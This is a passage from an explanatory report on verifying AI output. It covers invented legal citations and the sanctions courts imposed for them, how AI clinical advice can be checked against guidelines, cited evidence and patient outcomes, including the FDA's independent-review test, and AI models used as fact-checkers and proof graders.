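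On 3 June 2026 the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether a filing used AI and that the signer has personally reviewed it. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if the two lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) extended Sethi's suspension to the immigration courts.

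Their clients had won the petition months earlier. An invented citation shows that nobody checked the support for an argument, but the argument can still be right.

### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges' staff have skipped the check too. In October 2025, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained errors. Bloomberg Law's *Judges called out for nonfactual rulings admit to use of AI* (2025) reports that an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey did research with ChatGPT, and the resulting order contained invented quotations. A law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity to help draft an order, which referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case.

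Wingate's order concerned a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. On 22 October 2026, an appeals court cancelled his later injunction against the law and reassigned the case, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026).

A judge's mistake can spread further than a lawyer's, because other lawyers cite what judges write. Above the Law's *Federal judge pulls opinion with fake quotes* (2025) notes that shareholders in a related lawsuit had already cited Judge Neals's opinion as persuasive before he withdrew it. Anyone who checked their citation would have found a real opinion by a federal judge that contained invented quotations.

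### Real cases that don't support the claim

Finding that a judgment exists does not show that it supports the argument. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes fabrications, meaning cases or quotations that don't exist, from inaccuracies, such as a real case cited for something it does not hold. Sethi's filings contained both:

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "Lay v. Holder" | Look up the citation |
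| Invented quotation | A sentence attributed to *Kamalthas v. INS* | Search the judgment for the words |
| Real case on another subject | *Singh v. Gonzales*, cited on whether translation errors make a witness less credible, but about a motion filed too late | Skim the judgment |
| Real case that touches on the subject but doesn't support the claim | *Udo v. Garland*, cited to show that reports on a country's conditions can support an asylum claim, but mentioning them only to say that those in an earlier case had little value | Read the judgment closely |

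A program can do the first two checks, but the last two require someone to understand the judgment. The Ninth Circuit thinks inaccuracies may prove more dangerous in the long run because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. Some inaccuracies are also hard to tell apart from ordinary bad reasoning.

A lawyer can turn an easily found error into one that is hard to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of invented quotations in a brief. The next day the opposing lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks, so a search for false quotations would find nothing, but it still described the cases wrongly.

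### How often legal research tools are wrong

Companies that sell legal databases also offer AI tools that retrieve judgments before writing an answer. Some vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the first preregistered study of such tools, which means they published their plan before collecting the results. They put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and the general-purpose model GPT-4. Some questions contained a false premise. For example, they asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority.

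An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or its source did not support it. By that standard, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's research tool in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4.

The broad definition matters. Following the study, the Ninth Circuit notes that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never cite an invented case. But the court's order swaps the study's figures, giving 17% for Westlaw and 33% for Lexis. The study is real and contains both numbers, so a reader would have to open it to notice the error.

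These rates date from 2024, and the tools have changed since. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit knew of no newer independent data and thought the rates might have fallen. They have not fallen to zero, since Vaquill reports that a lawyer in an April 2026 case before another appeals court admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The database has 117 cases involving American lawyers that name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of them name one sold to lawyers. We can't tell from these numbers which tools are safest, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each.

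### Why the check gets skipped

Most of the evidence about motives comes from lawyers facing punishment, who are not always candid. One federal prosecutor whose brief contained invented quotations said he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. According to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*, he did not at first mention using AI.

Reliance on colleagues is the best-documented reason for skipping the check. Sethi and Rounds left the checking to their brief writers. In a 2025 lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, a lawyer sent an AI-generated outline to a second law firm, which added the outline's research to a brief. techyes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research* quotes Judge Wilner's finding that apparently nobody at either firm had checked that research. When several people handle a brief, each can reasonably assume that someone else has looked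 up the cases, so extra reviewers may add no protection.

Some lawyers assume that the tool has done the checking. Vendors encouraged this assumption. Charlotin found that most of them overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). A search engine can create the same false confidence. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer to an internet search, as quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

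Time pressure contributes to some cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware lawyer received a faulty brief at the last minute from two lawyers he was working with. The judge fined them $3,000 but did not fine him. Deadlines can't explain every case, though, because some lawyers still don't check when they have just been caught and have strong reason to. When Judge Wilner asked the second firm for an explanation, it resubmitted the brief with much more invented material than he had first noticed. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) reports that a New York judge ended a case in February 2026 after a lawyer repeatedly answered requests for corrections with documents containing more fake citations.

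Invented citations are hard to recognize from the text alone. "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022)" has a plausible name and the correct format for the volume, page, court and year. Park and colleagues found that confident wording makes readers report fewer errors, which may apply here too, although their participants were not reading legal briefs.

Better models also make checking feel less worthwhile. Suppose one citation in 200 is invented and each citation takes three minutes to look up. Finding each fake would then take a lawyer ten hours on average. The lawyer might well conclude that checking is pointless, even though a brief with 30 citations would have a 14% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.995^30).

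### Rules, penalties and automatic checks

Some courts have made the duty to check more explicit. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, considered a certificate about AI use but decided against it. Such certificates may remind people who represent themselves to check, but they add little for lawyers, who already make the same promise when they sign a filing. Warnings are also easy to ignore. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a brief filed in a Texas district that had a standing order against unchecked AI output. Only one case in the brief was real, and the opposing lawyer had supplied it.

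Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Where the database gives an amount, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which two Seventh Circuit judges only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a third wanted sanctions.

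It isn't clear that penalties deter anyone. The *Mata* fine was widely publicised, yet recorded cases involving American lawyers rose more than fourteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Far more lawyers were starting to use AI, though, so cases might have risen even faster without the fine. The decline during 2026 coincided with harsher penalties and better models, so we can't tell from the totals which caused it.

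Automatic checks are more promising for invented cases because they don't depend on anyone remembering to look. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project, and Charlotin has built his own reference checker. A court could run such a program on every brief at filing and return any brief with a citation the program can't find. That would save judges' time and catch honest mistakes before they did harm. There is little evidence yet on how well this would work, and a brief that passed could still misdescribe the cases it cited.

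The program would also have to compare case names, because an invented case can carry the volume and page numbers of a real one. UNC Law Library reports that both Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation. Some judgments are also missing from the published series. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) mentions a proposal by the law librarian Shay Elbaum to make people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would force honest lawyers to find the documents, but copies can also be fabricated, as they were in *Mata*, where the lawyers supplied copies written by ChatGPT.

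Even legal databases can include invented cases. Judge Castel attached one of the invented judgments, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his *Mata* decision as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and took a few days to remove it. UNC Law Library found that only one other court has cited "Varghese" since, in an order disciplining a lawyer for citing fake cases.

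## Clinical recommendations: guidelines, evidence links and patient outcomes

A doctor can look up a cited study about as quickly as a lawyer can look up a judgment. But even if the study exists and supports the AI tool's advice, it may have left out patients like the one being treated. In medicine, advice can also be judged by what happened to the patients who received it.

A 70-year-old man who weighs 75 kilograms has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain can cause a stroke, so doctors often prescribe a blood thinner. The man also has severe kidney disease, and his creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter waste from the blood, is 20 millilitres a minute, about a fifth of normal. An AI tool recommends the blood thinner apixaban, 5 milligrams twice a day, and cites a large trial. The kidneys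 remove part of this drug, so too much may build up in his body and cause bleeding.

### Agreement with a guideline

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel of experts draws up after reviewing the research. Many panels grade each recommendation as strong or weak, and separately grade their certainty about the evidence from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and the panel lowers the grade if, for example, the trials were small, contradicted each other or studied patients unlike those the guideline covers.

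In 2024, KDIGO, an international organisation that writes kidney guidelines, recommended newer blood thinners such as apixaban over the older drug warfarin for people with atrial fibrillation and kidney disease up to stage 4 of 5. The man has stage 4 disease, so the AI's choice of drug agrees with the guideline. KDIGO graded the recommendation 1C, which means it is strong but based on low-certainty evidence. A checker that reported only "agrees with the guideline" would hide how likely new research is to change the advice.

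Software without AI can check whether care follows some guideline rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, with the help of other quality programmes, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the decision trees covered only some common conditions, and Penda's clinicians see a far wider range of problems.

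Language models' answers to clinical questions don't always follow the guidelines. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* tested several models on 130 questions, asking each question four times, and compared the answers with the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines. Relying only on its training, GPT-4o gave correct answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 12% of the time. The rest were inaccurate. When it was given documents to draw on, 87% of its answers were correct and 4% were wrong. Another model, which searched the web instead, answered 67% correctly. Newer models would probably score higher, but supplying the right documents is likely to keep helping, because a model can't reliably identify the current version of a guideline from its training alone.

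Someone still has to choose the reference documents. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that compares medical records with a guideline item by item. A doctor can therefore verify each judgement separately. The paper reports that medical experts chose the guidelines because the model was poor at suggesting them.

OpenEvidence, a widely used AI tool that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, does best where a guideline exists. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviewed eleven evaluations of the tool published between 2024 and 2026 and found that its accuracy varied in complex cases. The user's location may also matter. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions, and the answers to the American searches matched management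 guidelines better than the others did. The study was small, and the researchers rated the answers themselves.

### Patients whom the guidelines don't fit

Even when a guideline covers a patient, another authority may disagree with it. For people with stage 4 kidney disease, the 2023 guideline from American heart specialists rates warfarin and the newer drugs as equally reasonable, while KDIGO prefers the newer ones. Both would allow apixaban for the man in the example, but official sources give conflicting advice about his dose.

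American prescribing information halves the 5-milligram dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, or having a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre. The man has poor kidney function and meets only the last condition, so he would take the full dose. European prescribing information halves the dose for anyone with a creatinine clearance between 15 and 29 millilitres per minute, so he would take 2.5 milligrams. A program that applied both rules perfectly would accept the AI's advice under the American rule and reject it under the European one.

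Guidelines also go out of date. American regulators approved apixaban for atrial fibrillation in December 2012, so a tool that relied on an older guideline would probably recommend warfarin.

Recommendations for patients with several illnesses are even harder to check, because most guidelines deal with one disease at a time. In 2005 Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied every relevant guideline to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with five common conditions and found that she would have to take twelve drugs. Each prescription would have passed a guideline check, but no panel had considered whether the combination was good for her. If the man with kidney disease had also had a bleeding ulcer last month, his doctor would have to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of another bleed, perhaps without any guideline for that combination.

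Doctors can avoid this problem by writing criteria for a single case. HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI models, includes such criteria. An answer might gain points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 of the questions into Google in September 2026 and used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI Overviews against the doctors' criteria.

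The overviews earned 38.2% of all available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Completeness was low partly because the overviews were short, averaging 283 words, while a typical question had twelve criteria. More worryingly, when doctors had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, the overview made it in 22.2% of cases. Such criteria take a lot of work, though, because doctors have to write new ones for every question, and a doctor with a patient waiting won't have them.

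### Whether the cited evidence supports the advice

Suppose the AI tool cites ARISTOTLE, a 2011 trial with 18,201 patients in which apixaban prevented more strokes than warfarin and caused less major bleeding. The trial is real and supports the general claim that apixaban works better than warfarin. But its organisers excluded people with a creatinine clearance below 25, and the man's is 20, so the citation doesn't show that the claim holds for him.

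*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a reader has to check whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the situation at hand. A doctor could discover that the ARISTOTLE trial fails the third check only by reading its entry criteria.

A team at Stanford built a system called SourceCheckup to measure how often sources support medical claims. It generated 1,200 questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five leading models answered them and cited sources. The system split each answer into statements and used GPT-4 to judge whether any source in the answer supported each one. This produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors also reviewed hundreds of statements, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors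 agreed with each other.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reported the first results from SourceCheckup, and the team published the work in a journal in 2025. GPT-4 with web search performed best, but up to 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Only about 10% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. These rates are probably generous compared with the citation recall of AI search tools, because SourceCheckup counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, wherever the link appeared.

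Some sources contradicted the claim or covered a slightly different topic. GPT-4 generated the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source concluded the opposite. It also gave 360 joules as the recommended starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and use less energy. A hurried reader could easily miss the mismatch because both the page and the claim are about defibrillators.

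Patients' questions get less well-sourced answers than doctors' questions do. Sources fully supported only 30% of GPT-4's answers to the Reddit questions, even with web search. The models tested are now old, but Agnoli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Google's overviews had no citations for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. One parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

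Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between an overview's accuracy, judged by the doctors' criteria, and how well its sources supported it. Oumi's audit of factual questions had found a weak relationship. A reader who confirms every citation therefore learns little about whether the advice is medically sound.

### Audits of OpenEvidence

Tools built for doctors have largely solved the problem of invented sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about an operation on children. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33. Most of the other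 28 mentioned a guideline without enough detail to find it.

Neither result shows that the sources support what OpenEvidence wrote, and Lotan and colleagues state that they didn't test this. A University of Wisconsin–Madison team did find that OpenEvidence summarised some of its sources inaccurately when asked about drug treatments, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a librarians' association. The notice doesn't report how often this happened.

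Evaluations of OpenEvidence conflict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. They preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on every measure, including accuracy, source quality and ease of verification. But AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* reports that general-purpose models outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool in a study published the same month in *Nature Medicine*.

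Each result has a weakness. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed it. The *Nature Medicine* study used twelve graders from one institution. According to JMIR, OpenEvidence accused that study's researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, claiming that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The choice of questions may also explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues used questions mainly from OpenEvidence's users, while the *Nature Medicine* study used questions from an institution's version of ChatGPT, so the winner in each study was answering its own kind of user. OpenEvidence still won on HealthBench questions in Feng's study, but by a smaller margin.

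The ratings for verifiability deserve little weight. In the main analysis, doctors saw only the text of the answers, without citations, so they were judging how checkable an answer sounded. Two doctors who rated the same pair of answers agreed on verifiability hardly more often than chance. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, which would have been too short to read the sources even if citations had been shown.

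Interviews suggest that everyday checking is similar. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked AI answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or challenged the model with more questions. Some looked at which sources a tool had used, which gave them a sense of security. Recognising a respected journal in a list is much quicker than reading the article, but it wouldn't have revealed that ARISTOTLE excluded patients like the man in the example.

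### What one patient's outcome can show

The doctor could prescribe apixaban and see whether the man has a stroke, but would learn very little from the result. Suppose 10% of patients like him have a stroke on one treatment and 8% on another, and the doctor has no idea which is which. A stroke is 1.25 times as likely on the worse treatment (10% divided by 8%), so if he has one, the doctor's confidence that he received the worse treatment should rise from 50% to only about 56%. If he has no stroke, it should fall to about 49.5%.

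A trial can detect such a difference by comparing many patients. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of patients needed in each group is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle part measures how much the results of each group vary by chance. Because the difference between the treatments is squared, a difference half as large requires a trial roughly four times as large. No single doctor treats 6,400 such patients, so a doctor's experience alone can't show which of the two treatments is better.

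A single case can still show that an AI tool caught a particular mistake. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, examined an infant with help from a tool called AI Consult. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope that could mean a heart defect. Otherwise, she said, "That child would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the defect. The case doesn't show how often the tool prevents such mistakes or how often it causes others.

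### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, whose clinics use AI Consult, has measured the tool's effect on a much larger scale. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. As an officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review the notes and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks advice the officer can choose to read. Red marks a possible danger, and the officer must acknowledge the warning before going on.

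Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of their visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

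However, the doctors judged records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records. If a clinician had asked about a patient's allergies but not noted the answer, a prompt to write it down would improve the record without changing the patient's care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Staff at Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, so an independent test was desirable.

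*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed up 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

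Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. Adjusting can reverse the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic, whoever treats the patient, the unadjusted figures make the tool look worse than it is.

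The adjusted estimate is too imprecise to show a benefit, as it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group by the formula above, more than twice as many as the trial had, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same officer. For rarer events such as deaths, independent researchers calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

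The trial did confirm that the records improved. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of them were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. Better diagnoses probably help some patients, but many patients recover whatever the clinician does, and others don't recover for reasons no clinician controls. The evidence suggests that AI Consult improves what officers record and probably some of what they do, while its effect on patients' health is small or still unknown.

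Clinicians in the trial often did not fully follow good advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Ignoring the tool more often would have protected patients from the few bad warnings, but would also have discarded many good ones.

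### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments have tested the opposite mistake, doctors following bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The researchers offered one group correct advice and the other advice in which they had planted serious errors. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice.

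Doctors who could receive the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, according to a newsletter by the physician Bhargav Patel. The advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases where they appeared. The training was not enough to protect the doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Everyone had access to ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether doctors do worse with AI than without it.

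The evidence suggests that explanations do little to help doctors notice bad AI advice. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and chance could explain the smaller drop. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the illness, which should have warned the clinicians. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking study, written explanations even led people to accept convincing wrong answers.

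A separate warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored significantly higher. The light showed the doctors where to look for errors, but they also had to trust the models behind it.

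None of these trials tested whether citations help doctors notice wrong advice. A citation could help only if the doctor opened it, and it would help most clearly where the source contradicted the advice, as in the gambling example. In the ARISTOTLE example, the doctor would have to notice that the evidence did not cover patients like the man. Park and colleagues' readers were much worse at noticing omissions than contradictions, and a busy doctor may well be too.

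### The FDA's independent review test

American law relies on doctors to do this kind of checking. Companies normally have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a medical device, and software can count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, exempts some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

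- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It works with medical information, such as test results, patient records and published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

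In effect, the last condition lets a doctor's check of each recommendation replace the regulator's check of the system. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA still uses this legal framework in its new guidance.

The FDA published that guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency had not asked for public comment on the first version, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". One change makes it easier to sell software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

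For software to pass the independent review test, the FDA recommends that its makers describe in plain language what information it uses, how they developed and tested it, and which patients the underlying data represent. The software should also show how its reasoning applies to the individual patient and point out missing information. In an FDA example similar to the case of the man with kidney disease, a program suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease, identifies the guidelines behind them, and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria. It also reports whether any expected test result is missing from the record.

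Urgent decisions don't qualify, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved this limit from its discussion of the third condition to the fourth, but still didn't define "time critical". The FDA's reason for the limit is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which grows when they have to act quickly.

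A doctor in an ordinary clinic may also lack the time to check the advice. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per answer, calculated from Lotan and colleagues' figures, so a doctor who spent two minutes on each would need more than an hour. The legal condition is that the software is *intended* to make review possible. A maker can meet it even if hardly any doctor carries out the review, which would leave most of the advice unchecked by either the regulator or a doctor.

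The exemption is easier to justify for tools that mainly retrieve published information than for software that recommends a drug and dose for a named patient. For retrieval tools, a defender could fairly argue that doctors have always used textbooks without reading every footnote, and that requiring FDA review of every reference tool would keep useful ones from patients. But when software recommends treatment for a specific patient, the trials with planted errors suggest that even trained doctors accept some bad advice.

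Review time depends largely on what the software displays. For the man with atrial fibrillation, a list of 33 articles would be nearly useless. One line stating that his creatinine clearance is 20 and that the cited trial excluded patients below 25 would take seconds to read and would show his doctor that the decision needed more thought.

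## AI models as checkers: proof graders and fact-checkers

A doctor with eleven minutes per patient can't read 33 articles, and an expert needs more than a day to referee a proof. An AI model can do this reading quickly. But unlike a proof kernel, it doesn't follow fixed rules that make its verdicts sound, so how much to trust its approval depends on how often it accepts wrong outputs.

### How a fact-checker works

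FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) set the pattern for checking text. As *DecMetrics* (2025) describes it, a model splits the text into single-fact claims, compares each with outside sources, and combines the verdicts into a score. SAFE searches Google for each claim and judges it by the result snippets.

Models split text into claims quite reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. But the score depends on how finely the model splits the text. Suppose "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and won a medal" gets only the year wrong. The sentence scores two out of three if the model separates the place from the year, and one out of two if it keeps them together.

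Snippets are often too short to settle claims in research reports, where the evidence may be spread across a whole paper. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker for such reports called DeepFact-Eval. It handles each claim in four steps:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means.
2. It writes several search queries, retrieves documents and summarises them.
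3. It asks detailed questions about each document, because a summary can leave out the qualification that matters.
4. It searches again if the evidence is insufficient, and otherwise gives a verdict with reasons.

On 621 claims from 15 reports, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the expert-audited labels 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% of the time with GPT-5. SAFE agreed with the labels 55.9% of the time.

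Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a checker accepts too many unsupported claims or rejects too many supported ones. The published figures imply that DeepFact-Eval accepted roughly a quarter of the unsupported claims when it used GPT-4.1 and a fifth when it used GPT-5. SAFE also accepted about a fifth, but it rejected 59% of the supported claims, since such checkers often answer "unsupported" when a search fails. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted 99% of the supported claims but also nearly 80% of the unsupported ones. Such agents tend to treat a page on the claim's topic as support.

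Finding the evidence is often the hardest part of fact-checking. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models and systems on four sets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they supplied evidence that people had selected. The system that did best on biomedical claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them, but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. The most accurate model on the climate claims, at 62%, used no evidence, so the wording of the claims must have given away some of the labels. The language models tested were old, and current systems may handle a change of subject better.

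Judging a claim against a source already in hand is easier. In *FACTUM* (2026), an AI judge's agreement with people on 100 such judgments was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two people was 0.71.

### Errors in the human labels

All these figures measure agreement with labels that can be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 items from fact-checking benchmarks and found that 6.7% were mislabelled and another 9.1% were ambiguous.

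Experts also struggle to check research reports. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to label claims in their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and most of these had a planted error. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. Wherever an AI checker's verdict differed from theirs, they then reviewed the verdict and the reasons for it, and could change their label. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, they got 90.9% right.

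The first of those rounds shows where the improvement came from. The specialist switched to the right answer 80% of the time when only the AI was right, and gave up the right answer 17% of the time when only the specialist was right. When both were wrong, which happened for 11% of the claims, the specialist never found the right answer.

Huang and colleagues also reviewed cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels of an older benchmark, SciFact. Many of the labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. A review limited to disagreements can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the checker and the label made the same mistake.

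### How a proof grader works

The simplest proof grader is a model that labels a proof correct or incorrect. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. They scored each model by averaging the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of wrong proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted more flawed proofs and changed their verdicts more often when asked again.

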